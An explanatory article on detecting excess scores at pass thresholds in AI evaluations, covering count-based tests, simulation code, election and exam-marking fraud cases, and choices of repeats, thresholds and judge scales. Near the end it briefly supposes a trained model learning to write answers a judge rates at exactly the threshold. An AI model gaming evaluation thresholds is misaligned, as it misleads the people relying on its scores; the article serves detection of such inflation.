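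Taking the three counts separately for each n avoids this problem. With uniform pass rates, the items with eight repeats have about 111 at each of three, four and five passes, and the three counts are also about equal in the other groups. As with separate histograms, though, an excess can be too small to see in any one group. Suppose that in each of the eight groups someone moves 15 items from one pass short up to the required count. For eight repeats, the counts become 96, 126 and 111. The excess at four passes is 1.7 standard deviations, and none of the eight groups exceeds the usual limit of 1.96.

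Adding up the counts by their distance from the required count solves this. Across all eight groups, about 1,067 items fall one pass short, 1,307 just pass and 1,187 have one pass more. The count of 1,307 is 4.3 standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about once in 50,000 tests. If the groups need different values of K, the largest is a safe choice for the combined test.

### Simulating the histogram

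Simulation uses the whole histogram instead of three bars, and it can copy whatever scoring rule the evaluation used. The steps are:

1. Fit a smooth distribution of pass rates to the scores, leaving out the threshold region.
2. Draw many artificial datasets from it, with the same number of items and the same n for each item.
3. Measure the excess at the threshold in every artificial dataset and in the real one.
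4. Report how often an artificial excess is at least as large as the real one.

The first step is to leave out the scores that manipulation would have changed, so that a suspicious excess at the threshold doesn't affect the fitted curve. At a minimum, these are the required count and the count just below it.

Suppose that someone has lifted 40 of the 900 tasks from three passes to four, leaving 60 tasks at three and 140 at four. This code fits a beta-binomial distribution to the other seven scores and runs 10,000 simulations:

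```
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import minimize
from scipy.stats import betabinom

n, need = 8, 4
tasks = np.array([100, 100, 100, 60, 140, 100, 100, 100, 100])
k = np.arange(n + 1)
keep = (k != need) & (k != need - 1)        # leave out 3 and 4 passes

def loss(log_ab):
    p = betabinom.pmf(k, n, *np.exp(log_ab))
    return -np.sum(tasks[keep] * np.log(p[keep] / p[keep].sum()))

a, b = np.exp(minimize(loss, [0, 0]).x)
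p = betabinom.pmf(k, n, a, b)

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
sims = rng.multinomial(tasks.sum(), p / p.sum(), size=10_000)
gap = sims[:, need] - sims[:, need - 1]
real = tasks[need] - tasks[need - 1]        # 80
p_value = (1 + np.sum(gap >= real)) / 10_001
```

The fit recovers the level distribution and predicts 100 tasks at each of the two missing scores. The actual gap between them is 80 tasks, and the standard deviation of the gap due to chance is about 14. A gap that large practically never occurs in 10,000 simulations, so the p-value is about 0.0001, the smallest this code can return.

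A stricter version refits the curve to each artificial dataset, because the fitted curve is uncertain. Refitting matters most when few scores remain to fit. Five runs give six possible scores, and leaving out two leaves four, barely enough to test a curve with two parameters. With four runs, only three scores remain, and the curve can usually match them even if its shape is wrong.

For ratings, the artificial data also have to reproduce the agreement between raters, which creates spikes at whole numbers.

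### Round percentages in Russian elections

In *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014) applied a full test of this kind to seven Russian federal elections from 2000 to 2012, each with more than 90,000 polling stations. They suspected that officials who invent results prefer round percentages, such as a turnout of exactly 85%.

The percentages come from dividing whole numbers, so exact whole percentages are often impossible. At a station with 974 registered voters, the closest possible turnout to 70% is 70.02%, with 682 people voting. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted any percentage within 0.05 points of a whole number. By a simple calculation, 19% of stations should have a whole-number turnout or a whole-number result for the leading candidate or party. But small stations make that calculation unreliable, because every possible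 turnout at a station with 100 registered voters is a whole percentage.

They used simulation instead. For each station, they kept the real number of voters and drew a new turnout from a binomial distribution centred on the reported one. They did the same for the leader's share of the vote, counted the stations with round percentages and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. In 2000 and 2003, the real counts were within the simulated range. From 2004 onwards, they were higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was typically around 1,000 stations and reached nearly 2,000 in 2008.

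Rejecting chance still left other explanations, and much of the paper is about ruling them out:

- Officials might innocently round their ballot counts. Dropping every station with counts ending in zero reduced the excess only slightly, and the official forms listed ballots, without any percentages.
- Dividing small whole numbers creates spikes of its own, as Johnston and colleagues showed. Those would be strongest at 50%, where the Russian data had none, and they would also appear in the simulations.
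- Real voters may not act independently. Simulating groups of up to ten people who vote together didn't produce an excess.
- The method itself might find too many round numbers. It found nothing unusual at half percentages such as 84.5%, or in elections in Spain, Germany and Poland.

The shape and location of the spikes also suggest manipulation. They appeared only above about 70% and were highest at multiples of five. Each rose sharply at a whole number and fell gradually above it, as if officials wanted to reach or just exceed an appealing figure. Most came from 15 of Russia's 83 regions, and they almost vanished when those regions were excluded.

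Kobak and colleagues call the indicator "irrefutable", which is too strong for any statistical test, though the controls leave few innocent explanations. They also acknowledge that the indicator can't measure the total amount of fraud, because dishonest stations don't have to report round numbers.

One part of the method would go wrong with AI scores. Its simulations redraw every polling station around its reported percentage, including stations with suspicious values. With 1,000 voters and a turnout of 60%, the redrawn value has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, enough to smear out any spike 0.1 points wide. But redrawing eight runs around a reported score counts the chance variation in those runs twice. For 9,000 honestly scored tasks with uniformly distributed pass rates, it would predict 889 tasks at exactly 0.5, where 1,000 should occur. The difference is more than four standard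 deviations, so the analyst would find a false excess.

### Measuring the excess in the Regents exams

Scores on New York's Regents exams are also discrete, but they have up to 101 whole-number values, enough to draw a smooth curve. Dee and colleagues fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores around the cut-offs at 55 and 65. The curve estimates how many exams would have received each of the omitted scores if teachers had marked honestly. A sixth-degree polynomial would be useless for eight runs, because it has seven coefficients and would perfectly fit the seven scores that remain after leaving out two of the nine.

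They used the marking rules to decide which scores to leave out before fitting anything. The lower limit was usually 50 or 60, because schools had to re-mark maths and science papers that scored 60 to 64 and could choose to re-mark those that scored 50 to 54. The upper limit depended on the subject. In maths and science, a teacher could usually add just enough partial credit to reach the cut-off exactly. In English, one extra point on an essay typically raised the final score by four, so a paper at 63 would go to 67. This spread the excess over several scores above the cut-off.

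An analyst can do something similar for AI scores by asking how someone could have raised them. If a person could re-run single attempts, the excess should be at exactly the required count. If they could only repeat all eight attempts and keep the better set, some items would land well above that count.

Dee and colleagues then compared the exams missing below each cut-off with the surplus at or above it. The two should match if teachers only moved papers across the line, and they did, apart from sampling error. Averaging the two estimates gave the figure mentioned earlier, about 6% of all core exams.

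They also had to rule out an innocent effect of re-marking. Checking only the papers just below a cut-off would correct some marking errors, but honest corrections would go in both directions, leaving a surplus below 50 and 60 as well as above the cut-offs. The distribution was smooth just below 50. They also looked at maths and English tests for younger pupils in New York City, which had important cut-offs too but were marked centrally by the state. Those scores showed no jump.

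The exam analysis used only each student's first attempt. Retakes create bunching even when the marking is honest, because students who fail take the exam again and those who pass usually don't. If an AI evaluation's log records every run in order, an analyst can rebuild each item's score from its first n runs and check whether the excess is still there.

### A limit that needs no fit

When there are too few attainable scores to fit a curve, an analyst can still calculate the largest expected share of items at any one score. If an item has pass rate p, the chance that it passes exactly four of five independent runs is 5 × p⁴ × (1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 41% at p = 0.8. The expected share of a whole benchmark at 4/5 is the average of these chances across items, so it cannot exceed 41% for any mixture of pass rates.

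For any n, the most favourable pass rate for a score of k/n is k/n itself:

| Score | Largest expected share of items |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | 42.2% |
| 4/5 | 41.0% |
| 4/8 | 27.3% |
| 7/8 | 39.3% |
| 8/10 | 30.2% |
| 8/16 | 19.6% |

The observed share can be a little higher by chance. With 1,000 items, the probability that 450 or more score 4/5 is at most about 0.5%, whatever the pass rates are.

An excess beyond this limit means the scores are not simple averages of independent runs. Someone may have re-run the near misses, the log may contain a duplicated entry, or the scores may average over different questions, as with the prompt templates described earlier.

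A share below the limit is very weak evidence that there is no excess. Uniform pass rates put only 16.7% of items at 4/5, so the share could more than double without exceeding the limit. The formula for K gives a stricter limit because it also uses the neighbouring scores. In the earlier example with 600 tasks and five runs, lifting 40 tasks left 60 at three passes, 140 at four and 100 at five. That puts only 23% of tasks at 4/5, but 140 is 75% more than the neighbours' average. Independent runs can explain at most 58%, though with so few tasks the difference could still be luck. With ten times as many tasks in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.003.

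### When the test finds nothing

A test that finds no excess does not show that there is none. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, re-examined 45 thresholds from 36 published studies. For more than 44% of them, the data could not rule out a 50% upward jump in density at the threshold.

Fitzgerald recommends deciding beforehand how large a jump would be harmless, then checking whether the data can exclude anything larger. The calculation is simple when scores are whole counts. Suppose a benchmark runs each of 100 tasks eight times, and ten tasks fall one pass short of the threshold while 13 just reach it. The ratio is 1.3, and its logarithm is 0.26, with a standard error of √(1/10 + 1/13) = 0.42. Going 1.645 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a range from 0.65 to 2.6. The excess is far from significant, but the true number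 of tasks that just reach the threshold could still be more than twice the number that fall just short.

If scores are spread evenly over nine values and the two counts come out equal, excluding a 50% jump takes about 300 tasks, and excluding a 10% jump takes more than 5,000. In very large datasets, even a trivial difference can be highly statistically significant. The size of the excess is therefore worth reporting along with the p-value for both small and large datasets. If honest scoring would produce unequal counts, the analyst should first divide the observed ratio by the predicted one.

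### Further checks

A significant excess doesn't identify the mechanism behind it, as *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) points out for tests in McCrary's tradition. Comparing the result with other scores, other models and new runs can narrow down the possible causes.

A placebo threshold is a score with no special meaning, such as a half percentage in the Russian data, where the analyst runs the same test. If the test finds an excess there too, the smoothness assumption is probably wrong, or the scoring favours certain values. If it finds an excess only at the real threshold, the cause is more likely to involve that threshold.

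The placebo must be as easy to reach as the real threshold, which rules out 4/9 as a placebo for 1/2 in a pooled set of items. It must also be far enough from the real threshold, because if someone has moved items from three passes to four, any comparison that includes either count is affected. With eight runs, Frandsen's test has only three unaffected placebos, at one, six and seven passes. The one at seven may fail on a U-shaped benchmark for reasons unrelated to any threshold.

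The analyst can also test a model that was never trained or selected using the threshold, such as an earlier version, with the same items, judge and number of repeats. If it shows a similar excess, the items, the judge or the scoring rule is probably responsible. If only the trained model shows the excess, training is a more likely explanation, though someone may also have handled its results differently. Each model needs its own predicted histogram, because ordinary training changes pass rates across the whole scale. Training a second copy with a different threshold is more informative, if resources allow. If the excess moves with the threshold, for example from 0.5 to 0.75, averaging a few results is unlikely to be the cause.

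To check whether the excess is specific to one set of results, the analyst runs every item again, the same number of times, and keeps every result. For the 900 tasks in which someone changed 40 records from three passes to four, the new counts should be about 100 tasks with three passes and 100 with four, instead of 60 and 140. If the excess disappears, it came from chance or from something done to the first set of scores, such as selective re-running. If it returns, its source is still active. For pass/fail runs, a sharp spike that keeps returning points to the scoring or to runs that aren't independent, because independent runs blur any change in the underlying pass rates. For ratings, it could also be real optimisation, since a model may have learned to write answers that a judge rates at exactly 4.

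The analyst should repeat all the items, including those far from the threshold. If pass rates are uniformly distributed, about 40% of tasks with an honest score of exactly four out of eight will score below 0.5 on eight new runs. An analyst who repeated only the tasks that had barely passed would see many of them fail and might wrongly conclude that someone had inflated their scores.

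## Choosing the scale, the number of repeats and the threshold in advance

A team can prevent most false spikes and gaps by deciding before the first run how many repeats each item gets, where the threshold lies and which scale a judge uses. Deciding this early also shows that nobody picked the threshold or the number of runs after seeing which choice gave the better result.

### The same number of repeats for every item

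If every item has the same n, all items can take the same scores, the threshold is equally strict for all of them, and the histogram can have one bar per possible score. However, the team then uses as many runs on tasks the model always solves as on tasks near the threshold. A team that wants extra runs for the uncertain tasks can score every item on its first five runs and use the later runs only to estimate pass rates.

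Crashes make the number of completed repeats uneven, so the plan needs a rule for them. Repeating a run is reasonable if the model didn't cause the crash, as with a server failure. If the model ran out of time or gave an unreadable answer, the run should count as a failure, because replacing it would tend to raise the score.

### How many repeats

More repeats bring the attainable scores closer together and make each score more accurate, but the spacing shrinks faster than the error. With n pass/fail runs per item, the spacing is 1/n. The sampling error, which is the standard deviation of an item's score over repeated evaluations, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the item's probability of passing. When p is 0.5, this is 0.5/√n. Four times as many runs halve the error but cut the spacing to a quarter.

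| Runs | Spacing | Sampling error at p = 0.5 | Spacing ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.177 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

With four runs, an item with p = 0.5 has a 37.5% chance of scoring 0.5 and a 25% chance of scoring 0.75. With 100 runs, it has an 8.0% chance of scoring 0.50 and a 7.8% chance of scoring 0.51, so neighbouring bars are nearly the same height.

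Spikes can still appear with 100 pass/fail runs, because the average score is always a multiple of 0.01. If the bins are 0.005 wide, about half of them will be empty. If they are 0.015 wide, they will alternate between containing two possible scores and one, so every other bar will be about twice as tall as its neighbours.

Extra repeats also reduce only the variation between runs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a fitted model in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. It attributes most of the remaining variation to other parts of the test set-up. Lowering the temperature steadies scores without extra runs, but it changes the behaviour being evaluated, as *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) notes, citing earlier work.

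A pilot can show how much additional runs would help. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) took 20 stored responses per item, shuffled them 100 times and compared results from the first 5, 10 and 15 with results from all 20. On all six benchmarks, larger subsets came closer to the full result. A team could do this on a small sample of its own tasks and stop adding runs once the results barely change.

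### Dividing a budget of 8,000 runs

Suppose a team can afford 8,000 runs. It could give 1,000 items eight runs each, or 250 items 32 runs each. If pass rates are uniform, the two plans compare as follows:

| | 1,000 items, 8 runs | 250 items, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable scores | 9 | 33 |
| Items at each score (standard deviation) | 111 (10) | 7.6 (2.7) |
| Error of the mean, for a larger population of tasks | 1.0 points | 1.9 points |
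| Error of the mean, for these items only | 0.46 points | 0.46 points |

A histogram of 1,000 items run eight times each has steadier bars than one of 250 items run 32 times each, but eight runs blur the underlying pass rates. Suppose half the items have a pass rate of 0.3 and half have 0.7. With 1,000 items, the counts at two to six passes are about 153, 150, 136, 150 and 153, which looks like a plateau. With 250 items, the counts are about 19 at nine passes, 2 at 16 and 19 at 23, so the two groups are obvious.

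For estimating a mean, the plan with 1,000 items is better if the items are a sample from a larger population of tasks. If the team cares only about the items it ran, the plans are equally accurate because both average 8,000 runs. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for calls to a judge. At a fixed budget, using more items reduces the variance due to differences between items but doesn't change one part of the noise between calls.

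The larger set is also better for a threshold test. Suppose someone re-runs the items that fell one pass short of 0.5 and lifts half of them to the required count. With 1,000 items, about 56 remain one pass short, 167 just pass and 111 have one pass more. In Frandsen's test, the excess is 4.3 standard deviations even at K = 0.25, the largest allowance for curvature that eight independent runs could need. With 250 items, the three counts are about 4, 11 and 8. The largest K needed falls to 0.06, but the excess is only about 1.5 standard deviations because the counts are so small.

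If the team needs a reliable verdict on each item, it should choose 32 runs rather than eight. An item with a pass probability of p = 0.6 scores below 0.5 about 17% of the time with eight runs and 9% with 32.

### Stating the threshold as a count

A rule such as "at least 4 of 5" makes clear that an item with exactly four passes meets the threshold. If the software needs a decimal, the team can enter 0.7, midway between three passes (0.6) and four (0.8), so that the result doesn't depend on a tiny rounding error or on whether the rule says "above" or "at least".

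The disadvantage is that a count only makes sense with its number of runs, n. Replacing "4 of 5" with "8 of 10" in a later ten-run evaluation can change the chance of passing, which rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as n changes.

To choose the count, a team can decide which pass rates should succeed and which should fail, then calculate how often each rule gets them right. Suppose it wants items with p = 0.8 to pass and items with p = 0.5 to fail:

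| Rule | Chance that p = 0.5 passes | Chance that p = 0.8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| at least 4 of 5 | 18.8% | 73.7% |
| at least 6 of 8 | 14.5% | 79.7% |
| at least 11 of 16 | 10.5% | 91.8% |
| at least 22 of 32 | 2.5% | 95.9% |

Going from five runs to eight helps only a little here. With 16 runs, both errors are close to 10% or below.

### Finer scales for a judge

A longer scale allows more distinct average scores, but only if the judge uses the extra numbers. Three whole-number ratings can average to 13 different values on a scale from 1 to 5 and to as many as 298 on a scale from 1 to 100.

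Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three language models rate 15,406 responses. On a 0-to-100 scale, each model used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and 99.6% of its scores were multiples of five. For one model, 70% of the ratings were 85, 75, 45 or 65.

Counting distinct values overstates the detail, because a value used once counts as much as one used thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore also calculate an effective number of levels, which is 1 divided by the chance that two random responses get the same score. If a judge gives half its ratings as 85 and a quarter each as 75 and 65, the chance of a match is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375, so the scale has about 2.7 effective levels. The 0-to-100 scale had 7 to 10 effective levels, and the 1-to-5 scale had 3.3 to 4.2.

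Other judges use even less of the scale:

- GPT-5 gave about 20 distinct values on a 0-to-100 scale in a test by Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. Two thirds of comparisons between similar responses to the same prompt were ties.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Thai bar-exam essays on a half-point scale in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026). All 15 of its cross-graded scores were 3.5 or 7.5, although its written explanations were coherent.
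- In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), GPT-OSS models spread their marks for maths solutions across a 1-to-10 scale, while Qwen3 models piled theirs up near 10.

If a judge gives only multiples of five, the possible averages are five times as far apart as they would be if the judge used every whole number, and a round threshold such as 80 is one of the scores the judge gives.

A longer scale reduces ties for some judges but not others. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared ratings of a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, 42.5% of pairs tied on a 1-to-5 scale and 27.1% on a 1-to-10 scale. When Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, lengthened the scale from 9 points to 99, ties fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B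 but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

The scale can also affect the scores in other ways. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that judges agreed best with people on a 0-to-5 scale and worst on a 0-to-10 scale, with fractions allowed on both. Unusual ranges can be much worse. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini gave the top mark in 78.9% of its ratings on a 0-to-5 scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common rating was 7.0, at 58.5%. Converted to a 0-to-100 scale, a 5 on the first scale becomes 100 and a 7.0 on the second becomes 80, so with a threshold of 90, many answers would pass on the first and fail on the second.

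Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response. On a set of maths problems, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On open-ended prompts, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

A short pilot is the best way to choose the scale. If a judge uses only eight of the 101 values on a 0-to-100 scale, switching to a 0-to-10 scale loses little information and makes the lattice of possible averages easier to see.

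### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

A single rating hides how close the judge came to giving another one. Before a language model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The analyst can use these probabilities to average over all the ratings on the scale:

```
score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s)
```

Here s is a rating and P(s) is its probability. Dividing by the sum removes the probability of tokens that aren't ratings.

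On a scale from 1 to 3, a judge might give probabilities of 0.09 to a 1, 0.54 to a 2 and 0.27 to a 3, with the remaining 0.10 going to other tokens. The score is then (0.09 + 1.08 + 0.81)/0.90 = 2.2. If another answer gets 0.18, 0.54 and 0.18, its score is 2.0. The most likely rating is 2 for both answers, so ordinary scoring would give them the same score. Because the probabilities can take almost any value between 0 and 1, the score can take almost any value between 1 and 3, even from a single call to the judge.

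The method goes back to *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a framework in which a language model grades text. With GPT-4 as the judge, they reported a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries, well above earlier methods. That result doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because G-Eval also has the model write out evaluation steps (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

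Wang, Zhang and Choi found that a judge's probability-weighted mean rating was more accurate than its most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, where a judge has to score the preferred response higher, using the mean raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ties earned half a point, so breaking them at random would not have raised accuracy on average. When GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied, the mean was higher for the preferred response 72% of the time.

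*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's scores conflict with its own direct comparison of the same two responses. With Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% with ordinary ratings to 15.8% with a G-Eval-style score and 14.9% with the paper's own version. This evidence is weaker, because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison picks a winner. Random tie-breaking would remove about half of those conflicts.

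### When a smooth score doesn't help

Some services provide few or none of the probabilities. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), the software returned at most five alternatives for each token. Five alternatives may be enough for a 1-to-5 scale, but they can miss much of the distribution on a 0-to-100 scale.

A team can estimate the probabilities by running the judge repeatedly, but the resulting scores again fall on a lattice. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) ran its judge 20 times per response on a scale from 0 to 4. An average of 20 whole-number ratings on that scale can take only 81 values, spaced 0.05 apart.

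The probabilities may also be concentrated on one rating. In an example from the ChatGPT paper, a 3 had a probability of 99.7% and a 2 had nearly all the rest, so the weighted score is 2.997. If the threshold is "at least 3", an item that passed with an ordinary rating now fails. Many such items would form a narrow pile just below the threshold, even without any optimisation. A threshold equal to the maximum rating could fail nearly everything, because the weighted score falls below the maximum if any other rating has a positive probability.

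Asking the judge to reason before rating makes this more likely. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution on RewardBench from 10.3% of the scale to 3.9%.

A smooth score isn't necessarily more accurate. Girrbach and colleagues found that weighted ratings improved average accuracy on pairs of responses by up to 5 percentage points. But on benchmarks that compare scores with human or GPT-4 ratings, weighted and ordinary 10-point ratings did about equally well. The weighted method failed completely with one judge trained specifically for grading, and another model's probabilities were poorly calibrated. When Girrbach and colleagues instead used the probability of a "yes" when asking whether the response was good, most scores were close to 0 or 1.

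### What to store and report

The team should store every raw result in order, along with n for each item. From these, an analyst can rebuild any average, redraw the histogram, change the threshold or rescore each item on its first few runs. An average of 0.5 alone could mean that an item passed two runs out of four or four out of eight. For judges, the team should store the raw ratings and any token probabilities in the same file.

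A short note beside the histogram should give:

- **Repeats:** n for each item, and what happened to crashed or missing results. For example, "eight runs per task; server failures repeated".
- **Scale:** the values a single result can take, any conversion, and whether the score uses a judge's probabilities. For example, "pass or fail; score = passes/8".
- **Rule at the threshold:** the required count, such as "at least 4 of 8".
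- **Bin edges:** for example, "−0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 8.5 passes".
- **Jitter:** the width and seed, such as "uniform, ±0.5 passes, seed 1", or "none".
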